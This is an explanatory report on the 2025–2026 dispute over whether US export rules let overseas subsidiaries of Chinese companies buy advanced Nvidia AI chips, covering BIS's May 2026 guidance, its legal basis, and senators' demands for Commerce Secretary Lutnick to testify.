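# US senators' push to close the offshore Chinese AI chip loophole, June 2026

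## How US chip controls came to cover Chinese companies abroad

In June 2026 a small group of US senators pressed the Commerce Department to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced AI chips through businesses outside China. On May 31 the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had issued guidance that selling such chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still required a license. The senators thought the guidance came too late. They also saw another loophole, since a front company hiding the real customer might have AI chips made to order at a foundry such as TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures other firms' chip designs.

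The argument was partly about whether the law had a loophole at all, or the government had only left people unsure which parts of the law it was enforcing. The answer depends on how the rules developed in four steps between October 2022 and May 2025, and on a few basic facts about export controls.

### Licenses, chips and buyers

An export license is permission from the government to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Most goods don't need one. BIS decides which ones do, and for which destinations, users and uses, in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the act authorizes the President to regulate exports, mainly through Commerce, which keeps the list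 of controlled items, requires licenses for them and investigates violations. A license requirement can also apply after an item has left the United States, when someone ships it from one foreign country to another or passes it to a new owner inside the same country.

Companies can still export chips that require a license if BIS approves their applications. BIS reviews applications under a policy announced in advance, which can range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. It can change this policy without removing the license requirement. It did so in January 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

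The advanced AI chips in dispute fall under classification 3A090 on the control list, and the systems that contain them fall under related entries. Paragraph .a of 3A090 covers the most powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, and paragraph .b covers a less powerful group. The later confusion about Chinese subsidiaries concerned only the .a chips.

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and TSMC makes them largely in Taiwan, so a chip can go from the factory to a buyer in Malaysia without entering the United States. US law still covers it through the foreign direct product rule, which applies the EAR to foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain US technology or software. BIS has expanded such rules since 2020 to restrict what China and Russia can get, including fairly ordinary chips made with sensitive American technology, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens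 Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

Whether a chip sale needs a license can depend on where the chips are going or who is buying them. Suppose a Chinese cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary orders Nvidia chips for a data center in Malaysia. A control on shipments to China would not cover the sale, but a control on companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries would. The government could also require a license for every shipment to Malaysia, which would cover the subsidiary but also Malaysian universities and telephone companies buying the same chips. BIS wrote rules of all three types between 2022 and 2025.

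### From Chinese territory to Chinese parents

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. They required a license to send advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China or Macau, and also restricted chipmaking equipment. BIS restated its reasons a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS said China could use the chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and could use AI models trained on the chips to improve all of these. The 2022 controls were an interim final rule, which an agency puts into force before taking public comment. When companies complained about the lack of warning, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts.

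Because these controls depended on the destination, the Malaysian subsidiary could still buy chips. BIS addressed this in another interim final rule, which took effect on November 17, 2023. The rule extended the destination-based license requirement to more countries from which BIS feared chips would be diverted to China. For the rest of the world, it created a headquarters-based license requirement, under which a seller needed a license if it knew the chips were destined for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, wherever the buyer was located. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes. It includes China, which for export control purposes includes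 Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Malaysia was not on the longer list of destinations, so a Malaysian-owned company there could keep buying without a license, while a Chinese-owned one could not. BIS intended this distinction, writing that it wanted to prevent Chinese firms from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" to keep training their AI models. It also widened the foreign direct product rule so that US law covered a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, whether that company was the purchaser, an intermediate recipient or the final user. For license applications in the newly listed countries outside D:5, BIS would presume approval for most buyers but denial for those with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent.

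The requirement had limits, some of which came up again in 2026. It depended on what the seller knew. Ordinary checks will reveal a declared subsidiary's parent, but front companies are set up to defeat those checks. It was also not always clear who counted as the parent. The law firm Baker McKenzie recalls that the wording prompted questions from the start about whether a company could have several "ultimate parent companies", and BIS had still not settled the point in its 2026 guidance. The requirement applied to deliveries of chips, so it did not cover a Chinese company renting computing time from somebody else's data center. BIS did not write a license requirement aimed at such data centers until November 2026.

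### A worldwide rule and its suspension

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide and controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most advanced closed AI models. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 allies that the rule exempted from its restrictions and about 120 countries whose imports it capped, while adversaries such as China and Russia could get no chips. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which concerns chips made to order, also dates from January 2025.

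To create the worldwide license requirement, BIS moved the 2023 headquarters-based requirement for .a chips out of section 744.23 of the EAR, which covers particular users and uses. It became part of the license requirement for all destinations in section 742.6. Baker McKenzie describes this as converting an end-user control into a pure destination control. The change left no gap under the rule, because a Blackwell chip shipped to Malaysia would need a license whether or not the buyer had a Chinese parent. The requirement for the less powerful .b chips stayed in section 744.23.

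The rule never came into operation. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS, by then under the Trump administration, published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The agency argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and a later replacement rule, but gave no date for either.

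The administration did not present this as a concession to China. On the same day, BIS warned industry about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, about letting American chips be used to train Chinese AI models, and about smugglers' tactics for diverting shipments. But the announcement contained nothing about Chinese companies' subsidiaries, and Kessler's instruction, as BIS reported it, covered the AI Diffusion Rule with no exception for requirements that predated the rule.

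The announcement also left the regulations unchanged. An agency can use a press release to tell its staff to ignore a rule, but it has to publish a new regulation to remove the rule's text. Shortly after the announcement, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that BIS had not published one and that the EAR therefore remained unchanged. The rule's text stayed in place for another year and a half, until BIS formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule of November 2026.

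GAO examined this situation in its decision of May 12, 2026. It found that Commerce had described the rescission as "announced" on its web page but as "initiated" in the PDF of the announcement. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce had objected that the policy merely informed the public how it would use its discretion. The decision probably changed little in practice, since GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. But Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought it added to the confusion among exporters.

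This left it unclear whether the Malaysian subsidiary that wanted Blackwell chips needed a license. A lawyer could argue that it did, because setting aside the January 2025 changes restored the rules of November 2023. Baker McKenzie take this view, and Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* holds that the announcement changed none of the requirements from before 2025. A lawyer could also argue that the sale could go ahead, because the requirement for .a chips now existed only in section 742.6, as part of the worldwide requirement that BIS had told its officials to ignore. This possible opening, which lasted from May 2025 to May 2026, is the subsidiary gap.

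The reading that the requirement continued fits better with what BIS was evidently trying to do. BIS had warned against using American chips for Chinese AI models, and it is hard to believe that on the same day it meant to let Chinese companies buy those chips in Malaysia. Still, the printed text gave some support to the other reading, and companies with chips to sell had every reason to prefer it. The law firms' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both wrote after BIS gave its own answer on May 31, 2026, and it does not show how exporters understood the rules in 2025. Greenberg Traurig itself refers to "industry-wide confusion" and says companies may have broken the rules inadvertently. One respondent to the 2022 controls had complained, in a comment BIS summarized in its 2023 rule, that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them. BIS disagreed but promised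 to simplify them.

### The senators and the Banking Committee

The Senate's standing rules assign export controls, along with export promotion and defense production, to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. The committee also considers the President's nominees for Kessler's post. It can hold hearings, ask the department for records and draft changes to the law.

All three senators at the center of the dispute sit on the committee. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts is its senior Democrat, Andy Kim is a Democrat from New Jersey, and Jim Banks is a Republican from Indiana. Republicans hold the majority and the chair, so Warren could demand a hearing but not schedule one. The senators most wanted to question Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce and Kessler's superior. In early December 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he had agreed to testify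 voluntarily before the committee on December 17.

Warren was already following the AI Diffusion Rule before the question of subsidiaries became public. On May 18, 2026, she had GAO's decision printed in the Congressional Record, the official account of proceedings in Congress. BIS issued its guidance thirteen days later.

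## The May 31 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) is one page long. The agency posted it on a Sunday, which Rosenbaum and Levitt call a rare weekend release. In it, BIS confirmed that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for the .a chips when a Chinese company's subsidiary bought them in a country the older controls hadn't reached, such as Malaysia. BIS said exporters had recently asked about this.

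BIS probably hurried because of an anonymous memo rather than exporters' questions. The memo, dated Friday, May 29, and titled "The floodgates have quietly opened", had been going around Washington before BIS acted, according to the Reuters report that ran in The Star as *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). In *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, a Bloomberg report of June 5, Hawkins attributes the memo to people outside the administration. They argued that, in practice, US law no longer stopped Chinese companies from getting the best AI chips. That was an exaggeration, since exporters widely understood that BIS was still enforcing its controls on the 45 countries it had restricted since 2023, including China. But the memo alarmed the White House and Congress, and BIS responded within two days.

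### BIS's legal argument

BIS reached its answer in four steps:

1. BIS put the headquarters-based license requirement of November 2023 in § 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, and it covered both the .a and the .b chips.
2. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the .a chips into § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), as part of a new worldwide license requirement.
3. In May 2025 BIS gave up enforcing what it now describes as that rule's "new compliance requirements".
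4. The requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so the announcement did not touch it. BIS had stopped enforcing § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) only for buyers without a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

The word "new" in the third step matters a lot because Kessler's instruction had not separated the rule's new parts from its old ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already used the phrase "new requirements" in its May 2025 press release to describe what would harm American companies, so it did not invent the distinction a year later. But readers could not have learned from the release that part of the rule would survive.

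The regulations themselves gave exporters little help. In eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the government's online copy of that section as of June 8, 2026, the paragraph BIS relied on is headed "Worldwide license requirement". It requires a license to send the .a chips and related products "to or within any destination worldwide" and doesn't mention headquarters or parent companies. Language about headquarters is still in BIS's *§ 744.23 “Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use*, along with the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider operating abroad. But since January 2025 the headquarters paragraph there has listed only the .b chips, systems containing them, and a type of high-speed memory. In 2025, the provision on Chinese parents therefore left out Blackwell, and BIS had said it would not enforce the provision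 that covered it.

The exporter would have had to read a single sentence of the regulation differently depending on the buyer to reach BIS's answer. BIS was free to enforce the sentence that way, but it hadn't told anyone it was doing so.

The choice of section also matters because the 2023 requirement applied only when the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were going to a Chinese-headquartered company, while Section 742.6 has no such condition. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing* concludes that BIS could now hold a seller strictly liable, even if the seller did not know that the buyer had a Chinese parent. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* instead treats the May 2025 announcement as a return to the 2023 control on end users, which would presumably bring back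 the knowledge condition.

Hogan Lovells seems to have the stronger argument, because BIS cited § 742.6 as the source of the requirement and did not try to restore the old text. If so, the requirement BIS confirmed in 2026 is stricter than the one it introduced in 2023. A BIS spokesperson told Reuters that the agency was clarifying requirements "in place since 2023". That is true of who needs a license, but perhaps not of what a seller must know to violate the rule.

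### What the guidance left alone

BIS wrote that "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise complied with the EAR could continue to use, store, service and dispose of the chips they had "until further notice", and it did not try to get any chips back.

Hogan Lovells and Baker McKenzie both read that sentence as relief from General Prohibition Ten, a provision of the EAR that forbids people to use, store, service or otherwise deal with an item when they know that someone has violated export rules in connection with it. By BIS's account, any purchase of Blackwell chips by a Chinese subsidiary without a license involved such a violation. Without the sentence, a technician who replaced a part in a server containing those chips after May 31 could have committed another violation.

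The scope of the relief is unclear. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define a bona fide operator or say when further notice might come. Baker McKenzie adds that the term could cover several kinds of business involved in running a data center. A Malaysian company that bought servers in good faith and rents them out would seem to qualify. It is less clear whether a Chinese company's own subsidiary would, even though such a subsidiary would be the most obvious holder of chips bought through the subsidiary gap.

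Sellers received no comparable relief. BIS ended the guidance by directing readers to the procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, through which companies report their own possible violations. Greenberg Traurig suggests this may be a sign of closer enforcement and advises companies to review recent sales. Crowell & Moring tells companies assessing past non-compliance to consider whether they are eligible to disclose it. BIS could therefore still penalize a server company for a sale while allowing the servers to keep running.

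*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief by Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, objects to this arrangement. Burnham wants Commerce to start revoking Chinese firms' access to chips they obtained unlawfully, and infers from the data-center sentence that American firms had made illicit sales. That inference reads too much into the sentence. BIS evidently thought such chips might exist, but it would have had reason to write the same sentence without knowing of any sales, if only to keep customers and repair companies from panicking.

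The guidance also did not mention the checks foundries must make before manufacturing advanced chips to order. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, criticized the omission the same day.

### Whether there was a gap

Trump administration officials disagreed about what their policy had been. Hawkins reports that a BIS official, speaking anonymously, said the loophole had never existed and that anyone who shipped AI chips to Chinese firms without a license had broken the law, even before May 31. Other officials and some export control practitioners said privately that the license requirement had not been in effect until BIS published its view. At least some officials believed BIS's decisions in May 2025 had made the shipments legal.

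McGuire publicly took the second position. In the Reuters report carried by The Star, McGuire said the loophole had let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips without a license, and called this "a HUGE problem". In another post, quoted by Asia Times, McGuire was slightly more guarded, writing that non-enforcement had "potentially inadvertently allowed" the purchases, "all legally and without a license". McGuire was not a disinterested observer, having worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, whose rule was at issue. BIS also had a stake, because accepting McGuire's account would have meant admitting an embarrassing mistake.

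One claim in the memo could have largely settled the question. The memo alleged that in spring 2026 BIS had given a company a "written advisory opinion", a formal answer to a question about how the rules apply, confirming that the company needed no license to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese customers in most countries. The memo offered no evidence, and the BIS official told Bloomberg that the claim was false. When asked whether BIS had confirmed the loophole in any other written communication, the official replied that the agency was reviewing its records. That answer is less confident than one would expect from an agency sure that it had held a single position all year, though it is not an admission.

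The law firms mostly avoided saying who had been right before May 31. They told clients they needed a license and treated the earlier doubts as understandable. Crowell & Moring writes that the guidance "closes an ambiguity" that the AI Diffusion Rule's rollback had created. Hogan Lovells says the events of 2025 raised a real question about whether BIS was enforcing the headquarters-based requirement for the .a chips or only for the .b chips. Trade lawyers who spoke to Liu (2026) for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* also saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction.

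GAO's view is more useful as evidence because GAO reached it before BIS gave its answer. Its May 12 decision on the status of the non-enforcement policy, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), responded to a letter Warren sent in November 2025. After hearing Commerce's side, GAO described a "blanket non-enforcement policy" that suspended the AI Diffusion Rule's licensing requirements. The decision's footnotes cite § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A), the paragraph that BIS said nineteen days later it had been partly enforcing all along. GAO's account of the policy mentions no exception for Chinese-headquartered buyers, though GAO was not looking into Chinese subsidiaries and may never have asked about them.

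The same decision casts doubt on whether the sales were legal. GAO found that the AI Diffusion Rule remained in effect, and Pillsbury, another law firm, concludes that no legally valid action had excused anyone from complying. Read literally, this means that every Blackwell sale abroad still needed a license unless an exception applied, whether the buyer was a Malaysian university or an Alibaba subsidiary. Sellers had only BIS's public promise not to enforce the rule, and the dispute was about whether that promise covered sales to Chinese buyers.

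BIS's answer makes more sense as policy. The headquarters-based requirement for the .b chips had stayed in § 744.23, so a promise covering all .a sales would have meant that a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia needed a license for a weaker chip but not for a Blackwell. It is hard to imagine that anyone intended this. Some companies also acted as if the requirement still applied. Hawkins reports that firms kept applying for licenses to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia.

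BIS has a much weaker case that it told exporters what the rules were. It announced that it would not enforce a rule, listed no exceptions, and let a year go by. According to Hawkins, it twice drafted regulations that would have removed the problem, but put neither into effect. A seller accused of shipping to a Chinese subsidiary in, say, October 2025 could have pointed to the press release, argued that it had no fair warning, and might well have won. So there probably was a gap, though more in enforcement and public notice than in the regulations. The sales likely violated the rules, but BIS would have had trouble punishing them.

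### How long it lasted

The gap, if there was one, lasted 383 days, from the press release of May 13, 2025, to the guidance of May 31, 2026. Reuters and Asia Times both put it at about a year. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an "18-month enforcement gap", which can't be right. Eighteen months before the guidance, at the end of November 2024, BIS had not yet issued the AI Diffusion Rule, and the 2023 requirement was still in its original place. Even counted from January 2025, when the requirement moved, the gap was only about sixteen and a half months.

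### Who could have used it

Nvidia probably already needed a license to sell AI chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad before the guidance. A company official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for Nvidia, because Commerce had already imposed a license requirement on it in a letter. BIS can impose such requirements on individual companies without changing the general rules. Hawkins confirms that both Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), its main American competitor, face their own controls on AI chip sales to Chinese customers anywhere in the world.

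But most buyers don't get their chips directly from Nvidia. Other companies assemble the chips into servers and sell those, and the letters to Nvidia and AMD did not bind these companies. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that Nvidia knew of the legal interpretation behind the loophole and that the interpretation was relevant to the server companies. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) later made clear that the agency's answer also covered their products.

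Nvidia was more dismissive in public. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the loophole was a "social media story" and "not a live issue for our ecosystem", and that Nvidia's partners had always acted as though the loophole did not exist. Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* quotes a spokesperson as saying the guidance "reaffirms that NVIDIA's sales and vetting process is correct". Nvidia supplies its large partners, so it is well placed to know what they do. But it had an obvious interest in playing down the loophole, and it probably could not vouch for every distributor further down the chain.

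AMD did not respond to Reuters, Bloomberg or Al Jazeera, and TSMC declined to comment. Hawkins names Alibaba as a possible buyer of servers with Nvidia's most advanced chips, but the Bloomberg report includes no reply from Alibaba and does not establish that it bought any without a license. The report's only concrete fact about Alibaba is that suppliers had sought licenses to ship to its operation in Malaysia, which is consistent with their not using the loophole.

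### How many chips

The estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of chips that spread in the first days of June comes from a single unnamed chip industry source "with deep supply-chain knowledge", cited in a Reuters report in The Star. Reuters says the number of chips exported was unclear. It does not explain how the source arrived at the estimate, which chips were included, or who bought them. It is also unclear whether the source counted only sales made without a license.

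Other coverage quickly dropped the caveats. TrendForce's June 1 summary, *U.S. Moves to Block AI Chip Exports to Overseas Chinese Units* (2026), attributes the estimate to "sources", so a reader would assume that several people had given it. Hawkins had written in the Bloomberg report that it was "unclear whether any such sales actually occurred". But Stanciuc's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (2026) opens its account of the same story by declaring that the export ban had "leaked in practice", and Asia Times asserts that Chinese firms "were quick to exploit" the loophole.

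Other evidence for large sales is indirect. McGuire's view that Chinese companies had been buying the chips "very likely at scale" is an informed guess. FDD acknowledges that the number of chips sold through the loophole is unknown, but points to a surge over the past year in purchase orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are located. However, the region was also having a data center construction boom, and many of the buyers had no Chinese parent.

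Chinese demand does not show that the orders came through the subsidiary gap either. According to Liu, Chinese technology firms that could not get Nvidia's best chips at home had turned to data centers in Southeast Asia for computing power. They could rent time on servers owned by others, which the headquarters-based requirement did not cover. A Malaysian operator that bought thousands of Blackwell chips and rented them to a Chinese company would add to the orders FDD describes without using the gap.

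Sales of hundreds of thousands of chips should be traceable. A common type of AI server holds eight of these chips, so 200,000 would fill 25,000 servers, whose manufacturers and shippers would have records. Hawkins reports that Trump officials were looking into whether companies had taken advantage of the situation. Until someone produces manufacturing or shipping records, the evidence is compatible with anything from almost no unlicensed sales to a great many. Some unlicensed sales seem likely, since the rules were unclear for a year and customers badly wanted the chips, but the estimate of hundreds of thousands deserves little weight.

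### Beijing's objection

China's commerce ministry responded on June 4 by urging Washington to end its "discriminatory measures against China". Spokesperson He Yongqian accused the United States of repeatedly abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security", harming Chinese companies and disrupting the global semiconductor supply chain (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026).

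This familiar complaint does not help settle the argument in Washington, because the spokesperson did not address whether Chinese subsidiaries had been buying Blackwell chips or whether they had been entitled to. If the Chinese government believed its companies had just lost a legal source of the world's best AI chips, one might have expected it to say so, although it would also have had good reasons to keep quiet.

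Few people in the industry expected much immediate disruption. The lawyers and industry insiders in Liu's report thought the effects could be far more limited than Beijing's reaction suggested. TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet Digital Today, expected distributors and cloud resellers to bear the main burden, since they would now have to identify each buyer's ultimate parent as well as the buyer itself. Customers would keep the products they had already received.

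## Warren and Kim's call on June 1 for Lutnick to testify

On June 1, 2026, the day after BIS posted its guidance, Warren and Kim issued a joint statement accusing the administration of a "failure to update export control regulations over the last year and a half", which they said "may have inadvertently allowed" the most advanced American AI chips to reach companies headquartered in China. They wrote that Commerce could close the loophole that same day with "clear and comprehensive guidance". They also called for Lutnick to testify before the Banking Committee about his "reckless mismanagement" of BIS. The full text is in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*.

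Press reports were incomplete. The Reuters report *Sens. Warren and Kim blast Trump* (Alper, 2026) credited the joint wording to Warren alone and left out the sentence about guidance, so a reader would have thought the senators wanted only a hearing. But a shorter Reuters item, *Sen. Warren calls for Trump to close "loophole"* (2026), led with the call to close the loophole. Commerce did not immediately respond to either.

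### The accusation and the requests

The accusation was mostly fair. The word "may" was appropriate, since nobody had documented an unlicensed sale. Blaming the regulations was also reasonable, because BIS had left the AI Diffusion Rule in print for a year while telling its officials to ignore it. The "year and a half" was an exaggeration, since Trump had been in office for just over sixteen months.

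Warren and Kim were less careful when they described Commerce as "standing by as U.S. technology flows to the Chinese military". According to FDD, the New York Times had reported that day that the People's Liberation Army had sought advanced Nvidia chips for units that develop nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks and design war games. The Times report did not establish that the army had obtained any through a Chinese company's overseas subsidiary.

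The request for guidance looks odd because BIS had issued some the day before. Warren and Kim presumably thought the one-page document was neither clear nor comprehensive. They had grounds to think so, because BIS had not defined the data center operators it was excusing or mentioned foundries, but the senators didn't explain what was missing. They also didn't ask for a new regulation, although they had just blamed the old ones. More guidance could have clarified for exporters what BIS would enforce, but it would not have changed the confusing text of section 742.6. BIS later published answers to frequently asked questions about the guidance, but there is no evidence that the senators prompted them.

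The demand for testimony was about past conduct, and Lutnick had recently made a specific claim that senators could question. While discussing the budget before the Senate Appropriations Committee on April 22, he said, "We are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance", and assured senators that the United States was not selling Blackwell chips to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026). Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that a day later he asked House appropriators to fund more enforcement agents at BIS, arguing that the fines they brought in would cover the cost.

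If Chinese subsidiaries were buying Blackwells in Malaysia that spring, Lutnick's assurance could have been true only of shipments to China itself. It would have been useful to know whether he had already heard that exporters were unsure about the rule. FDD wanted Congress to go further than a hearing and investigate how many chips had been sold.

Warren and Kim gave no examples of the "mismanagement". Warren gave some in a July 29 letter to Lutnick and Kessler, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. She wrote that BIS had taken an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, up from 38 days in 2023, and had processed 20% fewer applications than its 2019 to 2023 average. She also complained that BIS had almost stopped updating the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies, but her figures were inconsistent. She wrote in one place that BIS had made no additions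 since October 2025 and in another that it had made four in 2026.

Much of this was a complaint that BIS was slow and that American companies were losing legitimate business as a result. The examples of licensing delays do little to support the claim that mismanagement had let chips reach Chinese companies, though an agency could be both too slow with routine licenses and too lax about China. Understaffing might explain both, since Warren pointed out that Commerce had lost about a fifth of its staff.

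### What senators had asked for before

Senators from both parties had been pressing Lutnick on chip controls since before he took office. On February 3, 2025, while he was still a nominee, Warren wrote to him with Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri. Three weeks later, Warren cited that letter in one to Kessler, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, to support her complaint that "we" had too often weakened export controls by leaving loopholes open, delaying updates and giving in to industry. She was criticizing earlier governments as well as warning the new one. She cited the letter with Hawley again when calling for action against chip smuggling, limits on Nvidia's H20 (a chip with less computing power that Nvidia sold in China) and stronger controls on chipmaking equipment.

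In the letter to Kessler, Warren also noted that Lutnick had said he wanted clearer controls, and wrote that she wanted them too. She asked Kessler to keep the worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips. Eleven weeks later, BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, which made the rules much less clear. FDD notes that Commerce also later authorized exports of more powerful chips to China in exchange for a share of the revenue.

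Tom Cotton of Arkansas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Lutnick about Malaysia on October 30, 2025. His letter, published by Senator Cotton's office (2025), was friendly. Cotton praised Malaysian officials for starting to act against smuggling and suggested ways for Commerce to help them:

- The United States could advise Malaysia on screening foreign investments and finding out who really owned new data center companies, so that officials could spot Chinese involvement.
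- Chip companies could add software or firmware to chips bound for Malaysia that would make them harder to divert.
- Shipments of chips with these safeguards could get faster customs clearance.

Cotton wrote this when the subsidiary gap had been open for more than five months, and he was writing about the country most often mentioned in connection with it. He treated the problem entirely as smuggling and did not raise the possibility that a Chinese company's declared subsidiary might order the chips and argue that it needed no license. Ownership checks would have helped find such buyers but would not have settled whether the sale was legal.

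It is unclear what Commerce did with Cotton's suggestions. By June 2026, chip tracking had Democratic support from Warren, who was cosponsoring a bill on it with Cotton, but the Banking Committee had not yet voted on the bill.

The third letter came after the Justice Department indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a large American server maker, and two other people linked to the company. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to export about $510 million worth of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China through shell companies and front entities abroad. On March 24, 2026, Banks and Warren asked Lutnick to pause and review every active license for advanced Nvidia chips and servers going to China and Southeast Asia, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Banks and Warren Urge Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Suspend or Reconsider* (2026).

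Warren and Kim argued that if Nvidia had failed to notice its customers in Southeast Asia diverting chips, it could hardly be trusted to monitor chips shipped directly to China. They reminded Lutnick that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had claimed in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". They wrote that BIS could no longer rely on assurances from executives who stood to gain from the sales.

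A pause would have stopped licensed shipments to China but had much less effect in Malaysia, where BIS was not requiring licenses from most buyers. BIS had no license to suspend when a front company claimed Malaysian owners, or when a supplier thought its sale to a Chinese subsidiary was exempt. There is no sign that BIS carried out the review. Warren did not mention one in her July 29 letter, although she discussed the agency's licensing record in some detail.

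Republicans shared the worry that American chips were reaching China through Southeast Asia, and had proposed some of the more practical remedies. Blaming Lutnick personally was more partisan, and no Republican joined the June 1 statement. Cotton had presented his ideas as a way to carry out Trump's plans. Banks and Warren had directed most of their criticism at Nvidia and treated Lutnick as someone who could fix the problem.

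The same division appeared ten days later at a Banking Committee hearing on AI. Warren accused the administration of giving "policy handouts to the highest bidder", a phrase her Republican partners on chip legislation were unlikely to use. But when she asked how worried senators should be about chips falling into the wrong hands, Feith, a witness who had served on Trump's National Security Council until 2025, answered "very worried". He also endorsed three bipartisan chip bills. The exchange is in the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

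### What Warren could compel

Neither Warren, the committee's ranking member (its senior minority member), nor Kim, the ranking member of its subcommittee for national security and international trade, could order Lutnick to appear. According to Inquisitr's *Tim Scott calls Lutnick's refusal to testify 'troubling and potentially telling'* (2026), the committee's rules let the chair issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify, with either the ranking member's agreement or a majority vote of the committee. Warren could help the Republican chair, Tim Scott of South Carolina, issue one, but without him she would need enough Republicans to vote with the Democrats.

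Warren could invite witnesses, and in a June 4 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), she asked Huang to testify at the June 11 hearing about export controls and Nvidia's business in China. He declined. At the hearing, she asked Scott to schedule votes that month on the three chip bills. Scott responded by asking whether she was yielding the rest of her time.

Warren had more legal power to get information than to get testimony. The Export Control Reform Act allows the ranking member of the responsible committee, as well as its chair, to request information about export licenses. Warren had asked Kessler before his confirmation hearing in February 2025 to commit to answering such requests promptly. In July 2026, she invoked a statutory power to demand records about the chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).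 Documents might show what BIS had told exporters, but they would be less useful for finding out what Lutnick knew, unless he had written it down.

### Whether Lutnick testified

By December 5, 2026, six months after Warren and Kim's call, Lutnick had not testified to the committee about the loophole. His subordinate Kessler answered questions about enforcement at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on BIS's budget on July 14, according to Rep. Young Kim's office (2026).

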